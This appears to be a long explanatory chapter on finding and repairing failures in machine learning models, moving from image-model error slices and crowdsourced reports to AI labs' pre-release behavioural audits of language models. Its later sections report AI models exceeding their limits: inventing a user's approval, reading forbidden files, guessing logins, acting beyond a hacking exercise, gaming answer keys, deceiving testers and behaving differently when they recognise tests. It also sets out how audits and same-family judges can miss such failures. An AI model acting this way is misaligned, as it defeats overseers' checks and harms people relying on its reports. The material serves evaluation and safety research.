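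These were one-hour sessions with help from Zeno's developers and no comparison group. The participants also found and measured the weak slices on the same data, so the sizes of the gaps need confirming on new examples.

### Two teams that thought they had tested enough

Most of the people in these interviews had few testing tools. The two companies that tried AdaTest, in which a language model suggests tests and a person picks the valid ones, were better prepared, but both still had gaps. One was the video-matching team, whose model had passed several outside reviews before one short session exposed new gender bias. The team fed the results straight into its own process for handling such findings.

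The other team's model picks out tasks in emails and meeting notes. The team had already used CheckList to check that changing a name didn't change the model's answer, but it had swapped names only for other names. AdaTest showed that the model could treat "Karen will implement the feature" differently from "I will implement the feature", even though people writing about their own tasks usually say "I". The team had also never tested sentences that open with a "while" clause before stating the task.

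The repairs that followed improved the model. While making them, the team realised that its earlier repairs had almost certainly taught the model shortcuts.

These two successes show that passing a review is weak evidence when the reviewers and developers think of similar tests. Ribeiro and Lundberg developed AdaTest and chose which cases to report, so we can't tell from these cases how often other teams would benefit.

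### Who should review?

A development team may be poor at imagining how other people would use its product. Ribeiro and Lundberg had 24 participants, half progressive and half conservative, test the toxicity filter Perspective. Each wrote acceptable comments for their own side and also while playing someone from the other side. Six other people judged whether comments attributed to their side were things they might appropriately post. They approved comments by real members about twice as often as comments by people playing a role.

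The result comes from only six judges and covers only differences in political opinion, but it applies directly to repairs. If a team trains its model on comments that the group itself would reject, the model learns a mistaken idea of what that group considers acceptable.

Users can also explain failures that developers have already noticed. For *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) trained a model to detect eyeglasses in portraits with over 99% accuracy. They showed some of its errors to online workers and asked why the model might have failed. They paid a dollar for every three photos, so the 163 reports cost roughly $55 before fees. A tool called Deblinder then arranged phrases from the reports on a map, with similar ones close together. Ten people with machine learning experience used it to form hypotheses about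 the failures. Seven suspected thin, clear or missing rims, and five suspected tinted lenses.

Like a coherent slice, such reports can't establish a failure by themselves, because they describe only errors. The model may recognise most clear-rimmed glasses correctly. The stated reason may also be wrong, since the people in those photos may have worn their glasses low on the nose. Deblinder therefore lets developers test the model on new photos, or darken the rims in an existing photo and see whether the answer changes.

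Cabrera and colleagues also retrained the model with 673 photos based on the most common hypotheses. It did better than a model retrained with 644 ordinary portraits at almost every training set size, though the benefit shrank as the set grew. The workers saw only errors that the researchers had picked out using labelled data, so the experiment doesn't show that users would notice such errors unprompted. The method also needs inputs that ordinary people understand, so it would suit photos of pedestrians better than financial records.

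*WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also lets users search for failures. Its website shows, side by side, the pictures that an image generator produces for two prompts. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until comparing them with those of "Indian people", which were of visibly better quality. Users who find a problem fill in a form, describing what they saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what a better result would look like. They can also tick a box if the problem concerns their own identity. Other people then discuss the report and check whether they can follow its reasoning.

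In a trial of the system, 45 students at an American university wrote 164 reports, about three quarters of which involved comparing prompts. Ten practitioners from industry found the reports useful and could imagine using the system. Nobody has yet reported fixing a model with it.

Having more reviewers did not necessarily widen the search. Race and gender made up 69% of the labels that students used for affected groups, and no report combined disability with education, for example. One practitioner suggested paying a bonus for neglected topics.

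Checking the reports by majority vote can also miss harms that most reviewers don't recognise. On average, about 80% of the online workers who checked a report could see why its author found the output harmful. But in a few cases, the researchers understood the harm and most of the workers did not. Deng and colleagues suspect that the people who wrote these reports belonged to groups with few members among the workers. A team that discards whatever the majority doesn't recognise will therefore tend to discard the very reports it recruited those users to write. It would be better to send a disputed report to someone who knows the group, and to use a proper test to measure how often the failure happens.

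### Which failure should a team fix first?

Most of the practitioners Balayn and colleagues interviewed would start with the most frequent errors. Two experienced ones would start with the rarest, because they expected to learn the most from hard cases. None had a precise way to judge how severe a failure was. A few relied on the model's confidence and would excuse an error if that confidence was only 60%. Confidence is a poor measure of severity, because a car that drives past a stop sign does the same damage however low its classifier's confidence was. Practitioners who read the *WeAudit* reports also wanted a scale for users to rate how serious a harm was.

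The effort needed to fix a failure also varies. One developer of an image-captioning system told Holstein and colleagues that collecting more data was a last resort, while a manager of another such system called it the usual first step. Sometimes a simple change is enough. When one captioning system kept labelling female doctors as nurses, the team replaced both words with "healthcare professional", which made the captions less informative but stopped them repeating the stereotype. Some teams tried a quick fix by blocking certain outputs, but found that the blocking itself harmed particular groups of users.

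A rough score can combine these considerations:

priority = errors × harm per error / weeks of repair

Suppose the road-sign team has confirmed three failures and plans to launch in six weeks. The team sets the harm of confusing two parking signs at 1 and rates the harm of the other failures relative to it. The figures are averages, since most missed stop signs cause no accident.

| Failure | Errors per 10,000 signs | Harm per error | Total harm | Who is harmed | Weeks to repair | Priority |
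|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confuses parking signs | 200 | 1 | 200 | The car's owner, who is fined | 1 | 200 |
| Misses stop signs in snow | 160 | 100 | 16,000 | People in the car and in crossing traffic | 10 | 1,600 |
| Misses a crossing guard's hand-held stop sign | 20 | 500 | 10,000 | Children on foot | 2 | 5,000 |

The team should start with the crossing guard's sign, even though the parking signs cause the most errors and the snow causes the most harm. That repair removes more than half as much harm as the snow repair and takes a fifth of the time. The snow repair can't be ready for the launch, so the team begins it next and keeps the system switched off in snow until the new version passes its tests. The team leaves the parking signs for later, although fixing them would take only a week.

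The team can test a ranking built on guesses by checking how wrong the guesses would have to be to change it. A parking error would need to be eight times as harmful as the team thinks for parking signs to tie with snowy stop signs, so last place is fairly safe. First place is less safe, because the error counts come from test photos. If snowy stop signs were a little more than three times as common on the roads where the cars will drive as in those photos, they would rank first. The team should therefore find out how often its customers drive in snow before it debates whether a missed crossing guard should score 500 or 400.

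The score also treats 500 parking fines as equal to one missed crossing guard, and many people would say that no number of fines is equivalent. The children did not choose to rely on the car, and they gain nothing from it. A team that takes this view can set a separate rule that every known failure of this kind must be repaired, or the model's use restricted, before release, and apply the score only to the remaining failures.

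## How do AI laboratories run the cycle on language models before release?

Laboratories test general assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT by looking for kinds of behaviour, such as lying about finished work or helping with fraud, and for the circumstances that bring them out. For example, a reviewer might hypothesise that a model invents the user's permission when an approval check blocks its task. Laboratories can't just count mistakes, as they could with a road-sign classifier tested on labelled photos, because assistants write software, discuss grief and operate computers, and many of these tasks have no single right answer. No fixed test set covers everything people will ask, either.

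Those circumstances may never appear in a data set, so the laboratory has to stage them. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, does this with an *automated behavioral audit*, in which one language model probes another in simulated conversations and a judge model scores the transcripts.

### How the automated audit works

A system card is the safety report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, describes an audit of about 4,100 sessions. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anthropic sells Fable, which has extra safeguards, to everyone and offers Mythos, which has looser ones, to vetted organisations.

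The audit starts with about 2,100 scenarios, most written by hand. They include attempts at misuse, opportunities for the model to misbehave on its own initiative, and routine work. An invented example is: "The model manages a company's servers. It needs a person's approval to delete anything. The disk is full, a deadline is close and nobody answers. See what it does."

A language model called the investigator then acts out the scenario. It writes the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a developer gives an assistant before any user arrives. It also plays the user and invents the results of the target's actions. It can rewind and try again, so one session may contain dozens of conversations. For example, if the target waits for approval, the investigator can go back and bring the deadline forward. It can also write earlier turns in which the target misbehaved, to see whether the target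 continues. In some sessions the target gets real tools on an isolated computer, sometimes with copies of Anthropic's code or the start of a staff member's real session.

The judge, also a language model, reads each transcript and scores it out of 10 on several dozen dimensions. It applies nearly all of them to every transcript, because even a conversation about personal finances can contain flattery or made-up facts. The scores depend heavily on which scenarios people chose to write, so an average of 2 for deception doesn't measure how often a model lies in ordinary use. Anthropic therefore uses the scores mainly to compare models.

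| Behaviour | Mythos 5.1 compared with Opus 5 | Compared with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned behaviour overall | Slightly worse | Better |
| Accepts claims of authority that it can't check | Worse | Similar |
| Bypasses a required human approval | Slightly worse | Better |
| Ignores explicit restrictions | Better | Better |
| Tries to reach outside its isolated computer | Similar | Much better |
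| Falsely claims that a task is finished | Better | Better |

Averages can hide failures here too. Suppose the judge gives 1 to a harmless transcript and 9 to a serious deception. If 1% of transcripts contain a serious deception, the average is 1.08. If that share doubles, the average rises only to 1.16, a change that would be hard to see on a chart. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best audit scores of any model to date. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared when it was tested separately as an agent, without the finished product's safeguards.

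Auditing the model alone can also give misleading results about the product. Fable 5.1 has filters that pass some risky requests to an older Claude model. When Anthropic ran a smaller audit of about 720 scenarios with the filters on, the full system scored slightly worse than the model alone, because the older models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. Anthropic points out that the older models are less able to do harm.

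People write most of the scenarios, decide what to measure, and read some of the results. For the whole alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1, which includes more than the audit, experts read hundreds of transcripts and spent "many person-days". Models screened the remaining tens of thousands of transcripts.

Outsiders can run audits of this kind with Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025. It uses the same three roles of investigator, target and judge. Anthropic used Petri for external comparisons of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used it to retest models that AI agents had repaired, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*.

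### What the simulations missed

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards against cyberattacks were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (21%) the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate for this exercise could plausibly be between 11% and 35%.

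In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators caught this and other recent cases that its own evaluations missed. Citing the incidents, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". An outside partner also found a case while testing Fable 5.1. The partner had confined the model to an isolated computer, or *sandbox*, from which it could send code to a compiler on another machine. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to read files it should not have had access to. The partner searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same unnoticed. Anthropic rates the incident as low in severity because the model hid nothing and altered nothing outside the test.

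Anthropic lists seven possible blind spots in its audit. Simulated scenarios differ from real use, and flaws in a sandbox can let the model recognize that it is being tested. The audit has few very long tasks and few scenarios in which several AI agents work together, and most sessions are in English. It doesn't examine a model's subtler behavior after a user has broken through its safeguards, and it has limited coverage of impossible tasks, which sometimes lead models to look for a way out of the sandbox.

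Some failures are too rare for an audit to find reliably. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, it found the model getting round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it checked. In one case, a check required the user's explicit approval before a destructive operation, and Fable 5.1 made up a quotation from the user giving it. Even if the audit's 4,100 sessions were a random sample of real use, finding no example of a behaviour would still be compatible with a true rate of about 0.07%, or 700 per million sessions. The investigator does better than random sampling because it tries to provoke failures, but it can only target failures that it or the scenario's author has thought of. Anthropic accepts that no feasible number of sessions could characterise the rarest behaviours and calls this an inherent limit of behavioural testing.

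Anthropic changed its tests in response to the incidents. It added measures of sandbox escape attempts to the audit of Mythos 5.1, and it says it tested Opus 5.5 on longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. Those scenarios can serve as regression tests.

### From a finding to a fix

Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 through the full cycle before releasing it in May 2025. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), Anthropic tested early *snapshots*, copies of the model saved during training, by giving them harmful system prompts in simulated conversations. Many were far too obedient and would even plan terrorist attacks if the system prompt told them to. Apollo Research, an outside safety laboratory, tested one early snapshot and found so much strategic deception that it advised against using that version even within Anthropic.

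Anthropic changed the training over several rounds and tested the newer snapshots again. It judged the problem largely but not fully mitigated in the version it released. The outside advice was therefore about a model that the public never received, and Apollo's finding is as much evidence that the early audit worked as it is evidence of danger. Anthropic still scores every new model on compliance with harmful system prompts.

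In a more recent case, Anthropic found a problem while training Mythos 5.1 but fixed it too late for that model. People reviewing transcripts noticed that some practice tasks rewarded the wrong behavior. The model had to do a job on a simulated desktop, but the screen showed a login page and it had no password. It could earn the reward by guessing common combinations such as "admin" and "admin123", or in extreme cases by creating a new access key to get past the page.

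To find out whether the habit had spread, Anthropic built new tests on simulated computers that had not shown this flaw in training. Every Claude model tested tried to guess a login in every run, and Mythos 5.1 tried something more serious in about 20% of runs. A later, wider check showed that around half of the computer-use training environments either rewarded such shortcuts or left one available.

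Anthropic had tested these environments before using them, but with older, weaker models that couldn't find all the shortcuts, and it had not rechecked old environments after improving its methods. It has since found that weaker models discover more shortcuts if they get much more computing time and better instructions. This is useful because a laboratory has to build the training for its next model before that model exists.

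Anthropic removed the faulty environments from later training runs and added tasks that discourage such shortcuts, but it released Mythos 5.1 with the habit still present. These changes therefore need to be tested on later models by repeating the login test itself, because a better overall audit score could come from improvements elsewhere.

Harm can also start before release, since a laboratory's staff use new models to write code and run experiments. Anthropic therefore audited Mythos Preview before deploying it internally, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a review process for this stage. The report argues that catastrophic harm is more likely to come from use inside the company than from customers' use. On that view, an audit only before public release comes too late for the riskiest period. But an early audit examines an unfinished model, so the laboratory still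 needs to repeat it on the version it releases.

### Two release decisions at OpenAI

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and began withdrawing the update within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. People tend to like agreement, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to agree with them.

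Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests showed good results, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured flattery. OpenAI launched the new version based on the test and trial results, and later called this the wrong decision.

The testers had the beginnings of a hypothesis, but nobody confirmed or rejected it. A small experiment might have been enough to do so. The team could have given the old and new versions the same 200 messages, such as a poor business plan or a one-sided account of a quarrel, and asked people who didn't know which version was which to mark undeserved praise. Instead, the company weighed the testers' vague worry against precise figures that measured something else. OpenAI said afterwards that it would give more weight to hands-on testing and treat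 behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a launch even when its metrics looked good.

Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

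OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The release alone doesn't show that OpenAI fixed the failures. Showing that would require results from both models on the same fresh tests.

A bad result doesn't always stop a release. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 although it scored slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour. That may have been reasonable, since it scored better than Mythos 5, the model it replaced, but outsiders can't easily tell what result would have been bad enough to stop the release. Mowshowitz (2026) makes this complaint about Anthropic's risk thresholds in general in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The company gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement call, which Mowshowitz thinks usually turns out well. For biological weapons, Mowshowitz asks Anthropic to make clear what score would have triggered the next threshold.

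### Does the cycle select for models that pass?

If a laboratory retrains a model until the audit finds nothing, the final model may be well behaved, or it may misbehave only where the audit doesn't look. Suppose, for illustration, that the laboratory retrains whenever the audit detects misbehavior, and that each round of training has a 50% chance of producing a good model, a 40% chance of producing one that misbehaves in ways the audit detects, and a 10% chance of producing one that misbehaves in ways the audit misses.

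| Resulting model | After one round | After retraining until the audit is clean |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves well | 50% | 83% |
| Misbehaves, and the audit detects it | 40% | 0% |
| Misbehaves, and the audit misses it | 10% | 17% |

Retraining is worthwhile here because it cuts the chance of a bad model from 50% to 17%. But the chance of an undetected failure has gone up, and running the same audit again won't reduce it. The example also assumes every round is a fresh draw. If training directly rewards whatever the audit measures, undetected failures could become more common than in this example.

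Anthropic's evaluations influence its training. The company tests snapshots of its models continuously during the later stages of training, and both the Opus 4 and the login findings led to changes in what its models learned from. Evaluations used this way may become less reliable, and Anthropic treats that danger as real. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview has a section on "contamination or 'Goodharting'", a reference to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

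Its main response is to keep tests and training separate. Except where noted, none of the evaluations in the alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1 use the same tools, prompts or detailed scenarios as the training, and many look for behaviours that the training doesn't directly target. This separation serves the same purpose as a holdout set, but it can't remove the selection shown in the table, which occurs as long as a person uses the audit's results to decide whether to train again. A laboratory could reduce that effect by withholding some scenarios until the final release decision and using them only once.

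The objection becomes more serious if models work out what their training rewards. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes a training task in which Fable 5.2 knew that the published answer was wrong but suspected that the answer key would reward it anyway. The model reasoned that an honest answer would score lower than the expected one, and it sometimes deliberately chose the answer it thought would score higher. A model that can do this could in principle also give the answers trainers want when training rewards good behaviour, without changing its inclinations. Nobody has shown that this accounts for the improvement in Anthropic's audit scores.

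Anthropic also replies that the audit is only part of its case. The *Risk Report* draws on experience with earlier models, on deliberately adversarial training experiments and on a review of how each model was trained, and Anthropic counts on monitoring to contain some of the remaining failures. This is sensible provided the kinds of evidence don't share a weakness, but several of them could, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

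### Models that recognise tests

Language models often recognise tests and may behave better during them, so the results may reveal little about their ordinary behaviour. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. The figure was higher in the scenarios that matter most for losing control of a model, such as those about resisting shutdown.

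Later models seem to do this more. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the figures from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed the audit transcripts, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice.

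| Model | Share of audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The card gives little idea of how the awareness changed those choices, as cheema objects. The awareness could skew the results either way, since a model might behave well because it suspects a test or do something harmful because it thinks nothing is real. When Anthropic examined an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1, it found cases in which the model apparently believed the setting was fake and meant to test whether it would refuse, and complied anyway. Such cases would make the model's behavior look worse in the audit than it would be in real use.

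The model's written reasoning doesn't always show when the model suspects it is being graded. In one simulated scenario, a user became heavily dependent on the model over many months. The model behaved well, declining to make the user's major decisions and repeatedly pointing them towards friends and a therapist. Although nobody in the conversation had mentioned grading, a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words returned phrases such as "reward-model scoring example". These translations can be wrong, so they are better for finding cases to examine than for proving what the model was thinking.

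Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, reports more direct evidence from an experiment that suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested. Suppression modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour in the audit, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. Other evaluations changed little. The review *Claude Opus 4.6* agrees with Anthropic that test recognition was not yet distorting the results much. But Anthropic had trained cooperation with harmful system prompts out of Opus 4 a year earlier, so the audit may have made that type of repair look somewhat better than it was. Suppression can also disturb other things inside a model, so part of the increase may be unrelated to test recognition.

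The effect may be larger for newer models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested two models on a programming task that offered a tempting shortcut, both with and without an added line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

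If the same effect held throughout an audit, the audit would understate how often the model cheats. Suppose a model cheats 7% of the time when it recognises a test and 34% of the time when it doesn't, and that it recognises 43% of tests. The audit would measure a rate of 0.43 × 7% + 0.57 × 34%, or about 22%, which is a third lower than 34%. These figures come from different experiments, so the calculation only shows the possible scale. The experiment covers one task over a couple of days, and peralice calls the work very tentative. The added line may also have hinted that shortcuts were unwelcome, in which case the model was following an implied instruction, as it should. A comparison with a line such as "please don't take shortcuts" would help separate the two explanations.

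Tests of ability can also become unreliable when a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp* (2026) describes runs of a web-search benchmark in which the model recognised the test and decrypted the benchmark's answers.

Anthropic's published principles for Claude say that it should behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic doesn't try to stop its models from noticing tests. Consistent behaviour is the right aim, since better models will probably recognise more tests whatever the testers do. But achieving it requires measuring how much behaviour changes when models think they are being tested, as cheema recommends. In the *Risk Report*, Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that awareness of tests may be more common than it believes.

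The Institute for Security and Technology argues instead that efforts to control such models can no longer centre on tests before release, and must focus on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use and regularly renewing their authorisation. Monitoring did catch the approval that Fable 5.1 invented during real work. But it can't undo harm that happens before anyone reacts, so it is a poor substitute for an audit where a single failure would be very harmful.

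### When the judge comes from the same family

In the audit of Mythos 5.1, the investigators were Mythos 5 and a variant of it without the usual safety training. Mythos 5 was also the judge, so it decided which of its successor's actions were concerning, although it had taken unsanctioned actions itself in the British institute's exercise. Models from one company are trained on similar data and ideas of good behaviour. If Mythos 5 does not treat guessing a password to finish a job as misconduct, it may not test for that behaviour as investigator or penalise it as judge. Agreement between the two would then prove little.

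Anthropic tests for one form of this bias by asking a model to grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, sometimes telling it that Claude wrote them and sometimes that another company's model did. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient towards Claude by about 0.1 points out of 10. It was the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias of this kind, so the model that served as judge did not show one. This is reassuring about favouritism, but the test does not detect shared blind spots, because a judge that considers password guessing harmless will give it the same mild score whichever model did it.

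Anthropic also had Mythos 5 check a near-final draft of the alignment assessment against the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 called the draft accurate and unusually candid but listed some omissions, among them two other observations by outside partners and some known gaps in the audit. Anthropic published the review with its own replies, saying it needed the partners' permission to describe the two observations and considered them milder than the compiler incident. The review was useful because it made these omissions public, but it came from the same model as the audit's scores, so it isn't an independent check on them.

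Human experts can check the judge by scoring a random sample of transcripts without seeing its scores. The sample should include many transcripts that the judge rated harmless, because experts who read only the flagged ones can correct false alarms but can't find the problems it missed. If the experts found problems in 3 of 300 transcripts rated harmless, the judge would be missing something in roughly 1% of them, or about 40 transcripts if it had passed 4,000. A judge from another company would also help, though models trained on much of the same internet text may share some errors.

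Outside testers can supply scenarios that nobody at the laboratory thought of, as happened in the hacking exercise, but they don't always check a model's alignment. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release. It used five tasks to test whether the model could greatly speed up AI research, and said it did not assess whether the model was aligned.

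## Which steps can run without a person?

Software can now search for failures, test explanations of them and try repairs on its own, if someone has defined the failure and supplied correct answers to check against. In the strongest published experiments, people still decided what counted as a failure and whether the tests were valid. People also still make most of the judgments about how serious a failure is and whether to release a model, though software has started to influence both.

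### From error slices to new training data

*HiBug2* connects the search for error slices directly to the repair of an image model. SliceLine needs attributes that somebody has already recorded, but HiBug2 uses one of OpenAI's GPT models to choose them. The GPT model compares pairs of images and lists the differences. It also suggests features that are likely to cause mistakes, such as those that make two similar classes hard to tell apart. The resulting attributes describe the main object, the background and qualities of the whole image, such as sharpness. The GPT model lists possible values for each attribute and assigns one to every image.

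The program then goes through combinations of attributes. Much like SliceLine, it prunes those that are too small, which here means fewer than 10 images. For combinations of four attributes, this was about 510 times as fast as trying them all. A slice counts as an error slice if the model scores more than 0.2 lower on it than it does overall. To repair the model, HiBug2 tags a pool of further images and picks those that match the worst slices.

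The table compares this selection with random images and with HiBug, an earlier tool. The scores are accuracy for classification and average precision for the other two tasks, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Extra training images | Image classification | Body pose | Object detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.780 | 0.822 | 0.651 |
| Random | 0.817 | 0.829 | 0.655 |
| Chosen by HiBug | 0.832 | 0.831 | 0.673 |
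| Chosen by HiBug2 | 0.839 | 0.839 | 0.683 |

HiBug2 did best on all three tasks. In classification, however, random images alone produced 3.7 of the 5.9 points gained, so most of the benefit came from having more data. In object detection, random images produced only 0.4 of the 3.2 points gained. These scores cover whole test sets, so they don't show whether the weak slices improved.

HiBug2 found 1,086 error slices in a model that classifies five kinds of bear and 11,357 in a small model that detects body poses. Many of these slices must overlap, and some are probably due to chance. A classifier that is 78% accurate on every kind of image would still fall below the threshold for an error slice on about 5% of slices with ten images.

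HiBug2 can also suggest slices that the data doesn't contain, by swapping one value for a similar one or by asking the GPT model for difficult cases. Models scored between 7.6% and 64.6% worse on these predicted slices than overall, depending on the task and the method. This helps find failures that can't be found with the original data.

People still have to choose the minimum size and the threshold, and someone has to label new images before a model can train on them. Unlike LADDER, HiBug2 has no step where experts check the attributes.

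### Auditing a clinical model in ten minutes

A medical model can fail at a new hospital because the scanner, the lighting or the patients differ from those in its training data. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) introduced ModelAuditor, which simulates these differences, or *shifts*, before release.

The user supplies the trained model and a sample of images. The agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asks what the model is for, whether a missed disease is worse than a false alarm, and what equipment and patients the model will be used with. Two copies of Claude then debate which measures to use and which of 22 simulated changes fit the setting. Software applies those changes to a tenth of the images and measures the effect. The agent writes a report and suggests ways to alter the training images so that the model learns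 to handle such changes. An audit takes 5 to 10 minutes on a laptop and costs about 50 cents.

In one audit, the user planned to use a prize-winning melanoma classifier with smartphone cameras in rural clinics. ModelAuditor chose to test it under changes in lighting and zoom, among others. Modest changes in brightness reduced the share of melanomas it caught from 59% to 47%. On a separate collection of less tidy photos, the classifier's AUC was more than 15% lower, as the audit had led Kuhn and Buettner to expect.

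The written report is less reliable than the measurements. According to the report, the classifier would miss one in three melanomas under typical clinic lighting, but it catches only 47%, so it misses more than half. A clinician who read only the report would underestimate the danger.

Kuhn and Buettner followed the agent's advice to retrain models for tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin photos. They report that this recovered 15% to 25% of the performance lost under real shifts. If a model's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.88 at a new hospital, this would raise it to about 0.89 or 0.90. They also write that the advice recovered most of the loss, which doesn't fit that range. The advice did work better than AutoAugment, a standard set of image alterations that isn't tailored to the setting. AutoAugment made the skin models worse on photos from another country.

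The agent's choice of measures matched an expert checklist completely, but this is less impressive because its instructions came from the same checklist. The catalogue of changes also limits the search. Altering brightness or rotating an X-ray leaves a chest drain in the picture, so these changes would not reveal that a classifier relies on drains.

### Looking for behaviour that nobody has described

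HiBug2 and ModelAuditor work on tasks where the correct answer is known. ProbeLLM, which writes its own test questions, also needs questions with definite answers. But an auditor of a language model may have to find a habit, such as a hidden political loyalty, without knowing in advance what it is.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how well an AI investigator can do this. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. One behaviour is giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, and another is subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour by training on either conversations that show it or invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate evasive answers or with a method called KTO, which also penalises confessions.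 Combining the two planting methods with the two methods of preventing confession gave four models for each behaviour, or 56 in total.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses. A run succeeded if another language model judged that at least one guess described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 configurations, one with ordinary chat alone and 12 that each added a different tool. The table gives some of the results across all 56 models.

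| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus varied texts for the model to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from the auditing tool Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The success rate depended heavily on how the team had trained the models. Averaged over the configurations, it was 51.3% for models trained with documents and evasive answers, but 22.2% for those trained with conversations and KTO. The best tool reached 86.6% on the easier group. On the harder group, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points. A laboratory doesn't know which group its own model resembles, so a tool's score on one group is weak evidence of how it will do in a real audit.

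Extra evidence sometimes made the investigator less accurate. With chat alone, it detected a model's excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, but with the Petri transcripts it did so in only 37. It spent much of its effort on ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation. In another case, the transcripts directly described a model that grows increasingly peppy, and the investigator misread this as flattery.

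The tools are improving quickly. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that an improved honesty tool raised the share of behaviours found in document-trained models from 42–44% to 83–91%, though these are the easier models. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is small by current standards, so a stronger one would probably do better.

AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms. Every model in it has a planted behaviour, and the investigator always submits ten guesses. A real audit has no answer key, so a person has to check all ten, and the model may have no hidden behaviour to find. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) adds that an automated auditor's results can depend on the context it receives, such as a codebase, and the people running the audit have to choose that context too.

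### Repairing failures that already have tests

Mitigation is the most automated step. Chen and colleagues asked AI agents to fix ten known failures, including deception, flattery and revealing private information, in small open models. Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and trained the model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their scores and code.

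Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each one, the program calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

It then combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero. If a method raises one benchmark from 60% to 80% and leaves another at 40%, the shares are 0.5 and 0. Their ordinary average is 0.25, but their geometric mean is 0, so an agent can't succeed by improving only the easiest test. The program also rejected methods that significantly lowered scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

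The best methods reduced all ten failures, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the researchers closed 20%.

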